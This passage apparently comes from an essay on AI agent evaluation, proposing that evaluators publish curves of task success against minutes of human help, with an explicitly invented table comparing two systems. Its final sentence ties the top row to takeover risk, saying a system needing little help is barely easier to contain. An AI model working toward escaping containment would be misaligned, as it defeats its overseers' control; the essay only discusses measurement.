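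The comparison with employees is also limited because a supervisor expects a new accountant to need less correction each month, whereas a system without lasting memory may need the same correction every time. A fair test that allows human help would therefore run long enough to show whether the need for help declines.

### Performance against minutes of help

Evaluators don't have to choose between the two kinds of test if they publish how performance changes with the amount of help. Feng and colleagues propose a similar procedure called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it misses the required success rate, a person on standby gives it approvals in the next round, advice and preferences in the round after that, and so on until it passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to meet the standard.

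That result is one point. Plotting success against minutes of help would show the rest. The figures below are invented, for an eight-hour job.

| Human help per job | System A | System B | The same person without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 85% | 77% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 96% | 91% | 5% |

System B is better alone, but System A makes better use of help. If the standard is 90%, neither passes unaided, A passes with half an hour of human help, and B needs two hours. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AGI has arrived could use such a table to check whether they differ only on how much help to allow. The last column is there to keep readers from crediting the machine with the person's work.

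One objection is that minutes of help aren't equally valuable. A mathematician can give away the key step of a proof in ten seconds, while someone else spends an hour confirming file names. Evaluators would have to record what the person did as well as how long it took. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) offers categories that could help them distinguish a hint from an approval. It compares levels of automation by who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to validate the results. At its second level, AI can do much of the research, but people still verify and accept the findings.

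Whether the agent or the human starts the help also matters. In assisted evaluation, the standby person responds only when the agent asks. An agent that confidently books a customer's advance payment as income won't ask, so it fails even though a reviewer would have caught the mistake in a minute. Publishing one result with help on request and another with a reviewer free to interrupt would show how well the agent recognises its own errors.

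Such tests would be expensive, because running 200 tasks at each level in the table would take more than 500 hours of expert time for every model. Each level also needs different helpers, since people who have already worked on a task know where the agent goes wrong. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the agent probably belongs and testing the levels next to it. They also suggest having another AI play the user in simulations, which is cheaper but no longer measures human help. An AI helper may share the agent's blind spots, and there is no clear way to convert its time into human time. Testing a small sample with real people, large enough to check the simulation, would be a reasonable compromise.

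A published curve would let readers see which rule about help produced a company's advertised score. The company could still advertise only its best point on the curve, but companies can already choose a favourable test. ARC Prize gave readers the same kind of information when it published Astra's scores with both harnesses.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably go further and drop the single threshold, since they want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI. The curve fits that approach because different parts of it matter for different goals. An employer deciding whether to buy an accounting system needs the rows that match its staff. Someone worried about a takeover needs the top row and how quickly performance rises just below it, because a system that needs five minutes of help from any willing person is only slightly easier to contain than one that needs nobody.
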